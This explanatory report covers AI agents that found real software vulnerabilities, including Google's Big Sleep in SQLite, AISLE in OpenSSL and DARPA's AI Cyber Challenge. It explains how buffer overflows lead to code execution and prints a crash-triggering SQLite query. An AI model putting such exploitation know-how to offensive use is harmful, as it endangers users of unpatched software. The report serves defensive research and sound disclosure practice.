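# AI systems that found real software vulnerabilities in 2024–2025, and what chatbot users could not see

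## How software flaws are found, proved and reported

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone harm a program's owner by making the program do something the owner did not intend. For decades people looked for such flaws by hand or with specialised testing tools. In 2024 and 2025, systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to find them too, in software that people use every day. Google's Big Sleep found one in the database engine SQLite. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, seven automatic systems searched for flaws. XBOW, an automated hacking system, reached the top of a public ranking of people who report flaws in companies' websites. Some of the finds were zero-days, vulnerabilities that have no fix yet because the software's developers do not know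 about them.

"Found a vulnerability" can mean anything from a plausible guess about some code to a working attack. Readers therefore need to know what each system did to judge whether these events revealed an ability that ordinary chatbot use had not shown.

### A write outside an array

MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, illustrates one common flaw with a few lines of the programming language C. The program sets aside memory for three identification numbers, in slots that C numbers 0, 1 and 2. It stores 123, 234 and 345 there, then stores 456 in slot 3, which does not exist. C does not check for this, so the computer writes 456 into whatever memory lies just past the three slots. This may have no visible effect, or the program may crash, or it may carry on with a corrupted value and go wrong much later, somewhere else.

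So far this is only a bug, because the programmer chose the number 456 and no outsider can change it. It becomes a vulnerability once an outsider controls what is written past the end of the allotted memory. In another of MITRE's examples, a program looks up the name of the computer behind an internet address and copies it into a 64-byte space without checking its length. An attacker who controls the name can make it too long to fit. The extra bytes, which the attacker chose, then overwrite neighbouring memory. That memory may include a return address, the number that determines where the processor continues when the current function ends. By changing that number, the attacker can make the processor run their own instructions with all the program's privileges. This can be more serious than a crash, which interrupts a service, because it can give the attacker control of the machine.

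Java and many newer languages prevent out-of-bounds writes, but C and C++, in which most operating systems and browsers are written, leave the check to the programmer. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks this flaw fifth, but with 12 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, more than any of the four types above it. Those four mostly concern websites. One of them is missing authorization, where a site fails to check whether a user may see or do something. This flaw doesn't corrupt memory or cause a crash, which matters a good deal when choosing a tool to find it.

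### Reading, static analysis and fuzzing

The oldest way to find a flaw is to read the code and ask what a hostile user could do with it. A skilled reader can find any kind of flaw this way, but the work is slow and few people can do it. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) describe human expertise as having been the deciding factor in complex systems, even after years of progress in automatic tools.

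In static analysis, a program examines source code without running it. It looks for patterns such as data passing unchecked from a web form into a database command. It covers a large codebase quickly, but it also flags many paths that cannot occur in practice. These are false positives, meaning reported vulnerabilities that are not real. The method is still productive. GitHub's security team had disclosed 500 catalogued vulnerabilities in open-source projects by 2023, and GitHub (2023) counts the static analysis tool CodeQL among the most effective tools in its audits.

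Fuzzing, which dates from 1990, means automatically testing a program with huge numbers of varied inputs to see which make it fail. Modern fuzzers record which lines of code run for each input, keep the inputs that reach new lines, and vary those further. Someone first has to write a harness, a small piece of code that feeds the inputs to the part of the program under test.

Fuzzers usually work with a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler builds into the program to stop it at the first memory error. The most common one, according to LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation, detects out-of-bounds accesses and the use of memory the program has already released, among other errors, and typically halves the program's speed. In the three-slot example, an ordinary build may write 456 and continue, while a build with the sanitizer stops at that write and prints where it happened. The developer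 then has an input that reproduces the fault, which shows that it is real. The report identifies the bad write but not necessarily the mistake that led to it, which may be in a different part of the code.

Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source projects, since 2016. It has helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs, according to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026). *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions across 878 projects. Many of the bugs were already in the code when a project joined, and the early sessions caught them at a high rate. After that, the daily runs mainly catch new mistakes; an earlier study cited in the paper traced 77% of fuzzing-related bugs to recent code changes.

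Even a simple flaw can survive years of fuzzing if the fuzzers never run the code that contains it. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives examples. GStreamer, which handles video and audio files on many Linux desktops, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. The fuzzers had been reaching only about 19% of its code, compared with 93% for the compression library bzip2. *Homo in Machina* (2022) reports that coverage usually levels off within 24 hours, after which a person has to write new harnesses or supply better starting inputs. Coverage of the PDF library Poppler was higher than GStreamer's, at around 60%. But Evince, a document viewer that relies on Poppler, also shipped with a library for an older document format. The OSS-Fuzz build left that library out, and a flaw in it let a malicious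 file take over the machine of anyone who opened the file.

Fuzzing can miss flaws even in code it runs often. GitHub gives the example of a web server with a function that divides by zero when one field of a request equals 4,312. A fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times and never hit that number, though someone who reads the formula can work it out in a minute. Other flaws need larger inputs or longer runs than fuzzers usually allow. One in the library libxml2 requires an input of over two gigabytes, while a common fuzzer stops at about one megabyte. Another, in Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, while fuzzers typically allow each run a few milliseconds. Fuzzing also identifies problems through crashes, as *Orion* (2025) points out, so the target has to be code whose faults cause visible failures. A shop's website can show one customer's invoices to another without crashing.

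### From suspicion to patch

In the example of the 64-byte host name, a reviewer who notices that the copy has no length check only suspects a flaw, because another part of the program may already reject long names. To trigger the flaw, the reviewer has to supply a name that is too long and see the program crash or the sanitizer stop it. An input that does this reliably is called a proof of vulnerability. It shows that the flaw exists and that input can reach it, but it is not yet an attack.

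An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of the machine. In the host name example, the attacker must place the right number exactly over the return address and must know where in memory the useful instructions are. To make this harder, operating systems shuffle memory addresses and block instructions from running in memory reserved for data. As MITRE notes, exploits therefore often need another flaw that leaks the addresses. Ciocarlie and colleagues call the gap between a crash and a working exploit significant, and say that people long had to close it by hand. Many crashes never lead to a working exploit. Defenders write exploits too, and CSET's *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle* lists exploitation, alongside discovery and patching, as a stage where AI can help them, since an exploit can serve as proof of a vulnerability.

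A patch is the change that removes the flaw, here perhaps a single line that checks the length. Patches can fail in ways a quick test does not catch. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) warns that AI-written patches frequently treat the symptom and leave the cause, or break a neighbouring feature. A patch also protects no one until users install it, so CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) counts the users' side as a separate stage, after scanning, triage (deciding whether a report is real, new and serious) and the release of a fix.

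When developers announce that their system has found a flaw, the system may have suspected it, triggered it, exploited it or patched it. These steps need not come in that order. For example, a careful maintainer may patch a suspected flaw without triggering it first. On a website, triggering and exploiting a flaw can be the same act, because someone who opens another customer's invoice both proves the flaw and gains something from it.

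Machines had gone through the whole sequence before language models could help. In August 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, where seven fully automatic systems competed for more than eight hours. They had to find flaws in programs that were new to them, patch their own copies within seconds, and attack their opponents' copies. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million and an invitation to play against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference. DARPA (2016) quotes the programme's manager, Mike Walker, as saying that any finish above last place there would be shocking. The setting limited what the result showed, because DARPA had commissioned the programs for the contest, filled them with bugs and run them on a specially built testbed, whereas the software people use is larger and much messier.

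### What an agent adds

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. If someone pastes the host-name function into a chatbot and asks whether it is safe, the chatbot may point out a possible flaw, perhaps correctly. But the model has no access to the rest of the program, which may contain a length check, and it cannot run anything.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a code browser, a debugger or a web client. The model outputs a request, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model as new text. In the host name example, an agent might search the codebase for every call to the function, find no limit on the length, write a test with a 500-character name, compile the program with a sanitizer and run it. If the program runs without an error, the output may show where the long name was stopped, and the agent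 can adjust its next attempt. Human researchers work in roughly the same way. An agent can work out 4,312 from a formula, as a reader of the code would, and then test it by running the program, as a fuzzer does.

Ciocarlie and colleagues observe that building an exploit is hard, but testing whether it works usually takes little effort and gives a clear result. This makes the loop effective, because an agent can try repeatedly and test each attempt automatically. For memory errors, the sanitizer provides the test. A model that is right one time in twenty may be very useful in a loop that automatically discards the other nineteen answers, though it is of little use to someone reading its answers in a chat window. The advantage shrinks where no quick automatic test exists, for example when the question is whether a website was meant to show a certain page to everyone.

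Some agents build on older tools instead of replacing them. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), for example, describes a system in which several agents work on top of OSS-Fuzz and a standard fuzzer. In guidance from October 2026, OpenSSF advises developers to run an AI search more than once, because results differ from run to run. It also advises them to keep finding and confirming as separate steps, because an agent that attempts both together often dismisses real vulnerabilities. OpenSSF adds that a short prompt with a hint about where to look can work surprisingly well, so by then a beginner no longer needed an elaborate setup.

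### Reporting a flaw

Someone who finds a vulnerability in another party's software normally reports it privately to the vendor or to the maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after an open-source project. The finder then keeps the flaw secret while the vendor or maintainers write a fix. The disclosure window limits how long the finder does so, so that a vendor cannot leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely without it becoming public.

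In 2024 and 2025, vendors usually had 90 days to fix a reported flaw before its details became public. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, followed its *90+30 policy*. If the vendor released a patch within 90 days, the team published the details 30 days after the patch, which gave users time to install it. A flaw fixed on day 47 became public on day 77. If no patch came, the team generally published the details on day 90, though a vendor close to finishing could ask for 14 more days. For flaws that attackers were already using, vendors had seven days instead of 90.

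As a result, outsiders often cannot check a claimed find for months. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of naming the affected product within about a week of each report while withholding the details (Willis, 2025). Big Sleep joined the trial, so for a while the public could know that an AI system had reported something in a given product but could not assess the report.

The 90-day norm is ending because of AI. In November 2026 Project Zero stopped tying publication to patches. It now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw is fixed, and *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets out cuts to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) makes deeper cuts sooner, to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 2027. Long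 delays made sense while nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, but Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common. Attackers can also now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Even a rumour may be enough. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found an unpatched flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. Project Zero is shortening its deadline gradually because the vendors it consulted objected, fairly, that a sudden cut would put unfixed flaws into attackers' hands.

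A reported flaw may receive a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. CVE-2024-39695, for instance, is a flaw that OSS-Fuzz found in an image library. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) draws on 39,080 such records. The number lets everyone refer to the same flaw but does not measure its danger. Separate severity scores rate how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow. A flaw can score high even if no one has written an exploit for it. Silvanovich says Project Zero sets its deadlines without regard to severity because a low score does not make a flaw harder to find.

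Many organisations also run a bug bounty, a programme that invites outsiders to report vulnerabilities, often for pay. Platforms such as HackerOne host these programmes and rank participants by their accepted reports. XBOW topped a ranking of this kind. The organisation that owns the software, or the platform on its behalf, triages the reports. The flaws often stay private even after they are fixed, so the public may be able to see a hacker's rank but not the reports behind it.

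## Case reports: Google's Big Sleep and the SQLite flaws

Google's Project Zero began building an agent for vulnerability research in mid-2023 and first called it Project Naptime. It became Big Sleep when the AI laboratory Google DeepMind joined the effort. In early October 2024, the agent found a flaw in SQLite, a database engine used inside many other programs. Google published excerpts from the agent's log, so outsiders can follow how it found the flaw.

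### Project Naptime

Glazunov and Brand (2024) designed Naptime to let an AI agent work roughly as a human researcher does, and they gave the agent four tools. A code browser shows the source of any function and lists the places that refer to it. A Python interpreter lets the agent calculate exactly and build complicated inputs. A debugger lets it run the target program on an input, pause at a chosen line and read the values there. The agent ends a run with the fourth tool, the reporter, by either giving up or declaring success. If it declares success, a separate controller checks whether the program really crashed, so a confident but wrong explanation doesn't count. Naptime compiles the target with AddressSanitizer, so most memory errors stop the program at once.

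The researchers had hoped a model would weigh several hypotheses within one run. It did this badly, so they started many independent runs and used the controller to pick out the successful ones.

Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's test of small programs with built-in memory flaws. Meta had pasted each program into a prompt and asked the model for an input that would break it. The model had to reply with a single string, without writing out any reasoning. Scores were low, and Meta concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in their current state. Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's prompt, then ran the same models in Naptime with up to 16 steps per run. In the simpler half of the test, the model has to overflow a buffer so that the program prints a score it could not normally reach. A perfect result is 1.

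| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 try | Meta's prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo's single-try score rose from almost nothing to 0.71 without retraining. Anyone who judged the model by its replies to the bare prompt would have missed most of what it could do. Still, the table overstates the gap between an agent and an ordinary chat, because a chat user lets the model reason before it answers. The weaker models also gained very little on a single try, since they could not reliably make several tool calls in sequence. Meta's prompt never mentions that the task involves exploiting a flaw, and when the researchers added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's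 twenty-try score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

The tools helped much less on the harder half, where the model must crash a more complicated program. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 in twenty tries, but the researchers then noticed that many of the programs had an easy crash that Meta had not intended. Without that shortcut, the score fell to 0.55, compared with 0.32 for twenty tries with Meta's prompt and the sanitizer switched on. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with the tools (0.22) than without them (0.27) on a single try, and did better with them only over repeated runs.

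Glazunov and Brand wrote that the tools needed substantial progress before they could matter to a security researcher's daily work, and they did not think they had built an autonomous researcher. Every program in the test contains a flaw that the model can reach through the program's input. In real software, much of the work is finding where to look and understanding what an attacker controls.

### From an old change to a new flaw

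For its first large trial on real software, the Big Sleep team chose variant analysis, which narrows the search by starting from a flaw that developers have already fixed and looking for similar ones that remain. Attackers do this too. According to Google Project Zero, exploits for variants of old, patched flaws kept turning up in real attacks, and fuzzing was evidently not catching those variants. The team also thought the task suited language models better than an open-ended search, because it begins with a concrete theory that a bug similar to the earlier one probably exists nearby.

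Big Sleep's researchers picked SQLite because Team Atlanta, a contestant in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, had found a less serious bug in it that summer. They collected recent commits (recorded changes to the code) and removed by hand those that were trivial or changed only the documentation. They gave the agent each remaining commit's description and the exact lines changed, and told it to search the current code for related problems that the commit might have left unfixed.

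The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large change to how SQLite plans certain queries. The agent guessed from the change that SQLite might mishandle some conditions in a query's WHERE clause, which determines which rows are returned. It read the functions involved, adapted a test included with the change, and ran it. The test failed because it needed an extension that the team's copy of SQLite lacked.

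The agent read the error message and looked for a substitute for the missing extension, which provided a virtual table. A virtual table can be queried like an ordinary table but gets its rows from code. The agent searched the source for virtual tables that SQLite already included, found several, and chose generate_series, which produces sequences of numbers such as 1 to 10. A few steps later, its query crashed the program because of a slightly different mistake from the one it had set out to find.

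The team notes that the agent described the suspected error only vaguely until it had a crash to examine. It then worked out the cause and wrote a short query that triggers the flaw: `SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1`.

This query generates the numbers from 1 to 10 and keeps the row whose ROWID, SQLite's own number for a row, is 1. For a condition on an ordinary column, SQLite passes the column's number, counting from 0, to the code behind the table. For a condition on ROWID, it passes -1 as a marker. The code behind generate_series treated that marker as a real column number. It subtracted 1, as it does for other columns, and wrote to position -2 of an array whose positions run from 0 to 6. The stray number therefore lands just before the start of the array, rather than just after the end as in MITRE's three-slot example.

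The contents of that spot depend on the compiler. In the team's tests, it held part of a stored memory address that the program used again moments later. Someone who can alter such an address may be able to change what the program does, so the team judged the flaw likely to be exploitable, though it did not publish an exploit.

The agent ran a debugging version of SQLite, which includes a check that the position lies between 0 and 2. The crash it saw was this check stopping the program. The agent therefore proved that the flaw existed, and people worked out what would happen in the version that users install, which lacks the check. The developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before any official release contained it.

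The model's training also helped. The model often went straight to generate_series without looking up which virtual tables existed, and the team joked that it seemed to know more about SQLite than they did. SQLite is famous and its code is public, so an agent could presumably rely less on its training when examining an obscure or private program.

### Why fuzzers had missed it

Fuzzing had missed the flaw, even though a short query could trigger it, partly because the flaw was recent. One existing fuzzing setup contained an older version of the function, without the mistake. OSS-Fuzz built SQLite without generate_series, much as it had left out the old document format in the Evince case. A third setup covered the right program, but apparently few people used it.

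The team then tried to find the flaw with AFL, a well-known general-purpose fuzzer. They followed SQLite's own instructions and made sure the starting inputs contained "generate_series" and "rowid", but AFL found nothing in 150 CPU-hours. Adding the keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary did not help much. AFL seemed able to find the flaw quickly only from a starting input already very close to the crashing query. AFL favors inputs that reach new lines of code, but this did little to guide it toward the flaw.

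This comparison is fairly weak. The 150 CPU-hours amount to about six days on one processor core, or an afternoon on a 32-core server, while OSS-Fuzz had spent hundreds of thousands of hours on some projects, according to Google (2024). AFL is also badly suited to database queries, because most random changes make a query ungrammatical and SQLite rejects it immediately. The team conceded that a fuzzer written specifically for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities, and it called its own results highly experimental.

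So the trial did not show that the flaw was beyond fuzzing. But someone would first have had to notice that the usual setup lacked the component, and then build a fuzzer that writes sensible queries. The agent needed neither step, which saves skilled people's time, the scarce part of the work.

### One success and an unknown number of failures

Anyone with the unfixed source code can run the agent's query and watch the program stop. This one case is enough to show that an agent built on a 2024 model could find a real memory flaw in well-tested software.

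Google Project Zero describes one "successful run" from a larger experiment but does not give the number of commits, the number of runs on each, or the number of false alarms, so readers cannot tell how often the agent succeeded. An agent that succeeds on one commit in five could have produced the same post as one that succeeds on one in five hundred. Laboratories have little reason to write up runs that found nothing, so a collection of case reports will make the systems look more successful than they are.

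The Naptime results suggest that failures were common. On the harder half of Meta's test, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed in nearly four out of five single runs, even though the programs were tiny and certain to contain a flaw. SQLite is far larger, and the commits did not necessarily contain a flaw.

A company deciding whether to buy such a system needs to know its success rate, because the rate determines how much each real find costs. An attacker may care less about the rate. Failed runs use computing time, but the controller discards them automatically, and one good flaw can be enough. A case report without a failure count can therefore still be a reason for concern, even though it is a poor basis for estimating how many flaws such agents will find.

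### The claim to be first

Google's team believed its find was "the first public example" of an AI agent discovering a new, exploitable memory error in widely used software. Headlines tended to drop these qualifiers, but they matter because other groups had already announced zero-days found with language models.

A week or so earlier, the company Protect AI had released Vulnhuntr, a free tool that uses Anthropic's model Claude to find zero-days in Python programs, as Dark Reading's *Open Source LLM Tool Sniffs Out Python Zero-Days* (2024) reports. The security company ZeroPath published its own list at the end of October. In *Autonomous Discovery of Critical Zero-Days*, Karger (2024) wrote that ZeroPath's tool had been finding serious flaws since July, including ways around login checks, in projects belonging to Netflix, Salesforce and Hulu. ZeroPath and Google were both describing their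 own products. Python normally prevents out-of-bounds writes, and a faulty login check corrupts no memory, so such finds fall outside the wording of Google's claim. ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reports Google's clarification that other AI tools had found other types of flaw before.

Team Atlanta's SQLite bug does not count as "exploitable" because it made the program try to use an empty memory address, which normally lets an attacker crash the program but do nothing more.

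A find by Google's own OSS-Fuzz project is harder to reconcile with the claim. On 16 September 2024, before Big Sleep's find, OSS-Fuzz reported CVE-2024-9143, a previously unknown memory flaw that a language model had helped find in OpenSSL, the library that encrypts a large part of internet traffic. The Hacker News (2024) describes it as an out-of-bounds write that could crash a program or let an attacker run code, with a severity score of 4.3 out of 10. OpenSSL is, if anything, more important than SQLite.

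That part was writing the fuzzer's harnesses, which Google began assigning to language models in 2023. The model drafts a harness, repairs it until it compiles, then runs it briefly and corrects obvious mistakes. After a longer run, it sorts through the crashes to find their causes. Google gave the model relevant definitions and existing tests from each project, so it had less need to invent missing details.

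By November 2024, these harnesses had covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The harnesses found 26 new vulnerabilities, all in projects that fuzzers had already tested for a long time. Google thinks the OpenSSL flaw had probably been there for two decades and that no existing human-written harness could have exposed it. Another vulnerability was in cJSON, a library for reading JSON data. A human-written harness already tested the function that contained the flaw, but the model's harness called the function differently.

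The word "agent" separates Big Sleep from the OpenSSL find, but the distinction is slight, because a model that writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again is also working in a loop with tools. Still, a fuzzer produced the input that triggered the OpenSSL flaw by rapidly varying data, while in SQLite the model itself wrote the query that triggered the flaw. The word "public" also supports the claim, since Google announced the model's role in the OpenSSL find only in November, after the Big Sleep post.

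Google's claim therefore holds against these rivals, but only for one method and one kind of flaw. The OpenSSL find was arguably more important to anyone who runs the software, because that flaw had been in released versions for years, while the SQLite flaw never reached users. It also required less of the model. SC Media reports that all 26 finds used code-bison, a coding model older than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Language models could thus help find some flaws before they could investigate much on their own, provided that someone connected them to a good fuzzer.

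### A flaw that attackers already had

Big Sleep's next well-known find was CVE-2025-6965, another SQLite flaw. Google's president of global affairs announced the discovery on 15 July 2025 in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025). Walker wrote that before Big Sleep found the flaw, only "threat actors" had known of it, and that they were about to use it. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

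The flaw is an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it and turns into a wrong value. Here, that leads to memory corruption. To exploit it, an attacker must be able to send commands of their choosing to SQLite. According to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025), the flaw affected every SQLite version before 3.50.2 and scored 7.2, which counts as high on the usual scale, although Google called it critical. Unlike the 2024 flaw, it was in software that people were already using.

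Big Sleep had help finding the flaw. In *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson told the news site The Record that the company's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers, had found traces of someone preparing to use a zero-day but could not tell what the flaw was. The group passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the vulnerability, the article says. Google would not say who the attackers were or what the clues were.

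Sandra Joyce (2025), who heads the threat intelligence group, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that without Big Sleep, a person who knew an attack was coming would have had to pore over two versions of the source code to find the flaw. That suggests the search was fairly narrow. The clues may have told the team which program to examine, and perhaps which versions to compare, but Google has not said so.

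As in the 2024 case, people supplied a starting point and the agent read the code closely. The attackers had found the flaw before Big Sleep did, presumably without this kind of help. The agent's contribution was to find it quickly when time mattered. Outsiders can check that the flaw was real and that SQLite fixed it, but they have only Google's word for what the attackers planned and how close they were to carrying it out.

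### From twenty reports to a daily scan

In August 2025 Google listed 20 more vulnerabilities found by Big Sleep, in a wider range of software that included an image converter, printer filters, a JavaScript engine and the database Redis. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reports that Google gave all of them the same priority for fixing and that their potential impacts ranged from low to high. Google withheld the details because developers had not yet fixed the flaws, so outsiders could not judge how serious they were. The multimedia project FFmpeg was among those notified, and its developers later complained about Big Sleep's reports.

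A human expert reviewed each report before Google sent it. A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that the expert was there to ensure quality and that the agent had found and reproduced every flaw without human intervention (the statement appears in Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20*). But the expert decided which reports went out. Google did not publish how many it held back, so the twenty might have been nearly everything the agent produced or the best of several hundred. The list is good evidence that the SQLite find was no fluke, but it offers little basis for judging the agent's accuracy.

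In *Stronger with every update* (2026), Google's Chrome security team says that Big Sleep found flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code during 2025. By July 2026, Big Sleep and a second tool, CodeMender, were running every 24 hours on all new changes to Chrome's code. In May 2026, the two tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, one of them critical. That figure covers one month, one product and both tools, so it isn't a total for Big Sleep, whose published finds are listed individually on a public tracker.

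The Chrome team was more impressed by a system it built around Google's Gemini models in early 2026, which it describes as more efficient, with fewer false positives. One flaw the system found had been in Chrome for more than 13 years and let a hijacked web page process trick the browser into reading files on the user's computer. The team runs its models over the same code several times and has added a "critic" agent that checks findings against each component's security rules.

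Google has continued to value fuzzing while adopting AI to find vulnerabilities. In 2024 the Big Sleep team expected a specialised fuzzer to match its agent. In 2026 the Chrome team uses both, and still finds fuzzing especially effective for flaws that arise when distant parts of the code interact.

### AISLE and OpenSSL

Google tested its own agent and chose what to publish about it. AISLE, a company that sells an automated security system, is a useful second case because outsiders control much of its record. In August 2025 it began using its system to look for vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, whose maintainers decide which reports become CVEs, how severe they are and who gets the credit.

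The first three flaws were disclosed on 30 September 2025. AISLE (2025) says its system found them within a single week in August. One dated from 2009. Before copying part of an encrypted message, OpenSSL compared the message's actual length with its declared length. The programmer had subtracted four where the check needed to add four, so messages that were too short could pass. Nobody noticed the mistake for fifteen years, though a person can see it by reading the line closely.

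Another of the three was a timing flaw rather than a memory error. When OpenSSL produced a certain type of digital signature on 64-bit ARM processors, the time it took depended slightly on secret values. An attacker who timed enough signatures very precisely might in principle have worked out the private key. The flaw caused no crashes or wrong answers, so an ordinary fuzzer would not detect it. Project Zero had hoped in 2024 that language models would find the kinds of bugs fuzzers miss, and a system built on them apparently found this one.

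On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL published twelve more vulnerabilities. The project's official list, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, credits AISLE researchers with finding all twelve, one of them jointly with an outside finder. In a statement published by AISLE, Tomáš Mráz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer, confirmed that the company had reported all of them and praised the quality of the reports. By AISLE's own count, it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 CVE numbers. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes that count with approval.

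OpenSSL rated one of the twelve flaws high severity, one moderate and ten low. The high-severity flaw works just like the one with the 64-byte host name. OpenSSL copied a value that comes with an encrypted message into a fixed space without checking that it would fit. It did so before checking that the message was genuine, so an attacker needed no key. Most of the others cause a crash at worst or affect features that few people use. One is in an output filter that OpenSSL's own command-line tools typically use only on VMS, an operating system from the 1970s. The flaws weren't easy to find, since many researchers had read this code before, but not every one gives an attacker a way into a web server.

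By April 2026, others besides Google were also finding flaws. OpenSSL published seven flaws on 7 April and credited AISLE with five, three of them jointly with other finders. One of the shared flaws could make OpenSSL read up to 15 bytes too many on certain processors. AISLE reported it on 6 January and Alex Gaynor of Anthropic on 10 March, 63 days later. OpenSSL rated it low because it occurs only under narrow conditions, but its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 9.1, or critical. Because ratings can differ this much, counting finds by severity score can mislead.

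In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort argues that the 63 days suggest the system around a model matters more than the model. Naptime's results with GPT-4 Turbo also support this view. But Fort is promoting the system his company sells, and AISLE had been working on OpenSSL since the previous August, so it may just have started earlier. He accepts that one shared discovery cannot settle much.

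Unlike Google's figures, AISLE's include a total that the finder did not control. Finding twelve out of twelve means that any report from someone else that made it into that release was a duplicate. Nobody knows how many flaws OpenSSL has, and later releases show that plenty remained, so the figure does not mean that AISLE found most of them. The maintainers can confirm that the reports were correct, but not how AISLE found the flaws. Only AISLE can say whether an autonomous system made the discoveries and how many wrong candidates its researchers discarded, and its posts about OpenSSL count only the successes.

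AISLE's lead did not last. OpenSSL published eight low-severity flaws on 10 and 17 November 2026, and its *Vulnerabilities 3.5* credits them to the security firm Trail of Bits, the Rochester Institute of Technology, the French government's cybersecurity agency and several individuals, but not to AISLE. OpenSSL doesn't name the finders' tools, so the list doesn't show how many of them used an AI agent to read the code.

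## A competition with planted flaws: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Nobody can work out what share of flaws Big Sleep missed in SQLite, or AISLE in OpenSSL. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge avoided this problem by planting flaws. The organisers copied real open-source projects, added new vulnerabilities to the copies, and had automatic systems try to find and patch them. Because the organisers knew where the planted flaws were, they could count how many the systems missed as well as how many they found.

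DARPA's contest, whose entries it called cyber reasoning systems, ran from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024, and seven went on to the final, whose results DARPA announced a year later. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*, for which they studied the competition database and the code of all seven systems. Several of them belonged to competing teams or to the company that ran the contest, and the winner, Team Atlanta, helped fund the research, so they are not disinterested. But they had data that outsiders lacked, and they describe the winner's failures as well as the other teams'.

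### How the final worked

The final ran for about 143 hours, during which the rules barred people from touching the systems. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers scored 48 tasks based on 24 real projects, 14 written in C and 10 in Java. The projects included the download tool curl, the Linux start-up software systemd, and Wireshark, a network traffic analyser with 4.9 million lines of code.

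In 16 of the tasks, a system had 12 hours to search a whole codebase. In the other 32, it had six hours and also received a set of recent changes to examine, much as Big Sleep had started from commits to SQLite. The whole-codebase tasks contained 33 planted flaws and the recent-changes tasks contained 30. Every scored project came with fuzzing harnesses, so the systems did not have to write them, a job that often determines whether a fuzzer finds anything, as the OpenSSL find of 2024 showed.

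The scoring rewarded repair more than discovery. A proof of vulnerability earned up to two points, a working patch up to six, and a correct judgment of whether a static analysis alert was real up to one. A system could gain up to seven more points by correctly linking the proof, patch and alert for the same flaw, or lose up to seven by linking them wrongly. Answers earned less the later they were submitted, down to half the points at the deadline.

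Wrong submissions also reduced a system's score on each task. Team Atlanta gives the multiplier as 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Contestants could therefore make a fair number of bad guesses with little penalty, though a volunteer maintainer might be less tolerant of them. A crash was enough to score, and the organisers awarded no points for exploits.

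### A real bug in the semifinal

The semifinal used planted flaws in five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the automation server Jenkins, the document reader Apache Tika, and SQLite. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, also found a flaw in SQLite that nobody had planted. That finding later led Google's Big Sleep team to examine SQLite.

Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* explains the bug in SQLite's text search feature. A user who sets up a searchable table can add options as name and value pairs, such as `case_sensitive 1`. If the user leaves out the value, SQLite reads one place past the last option. That place holds a zero because SQLite fills new memory with zeros. SQLite then treats the zero as a memory address and crashes.

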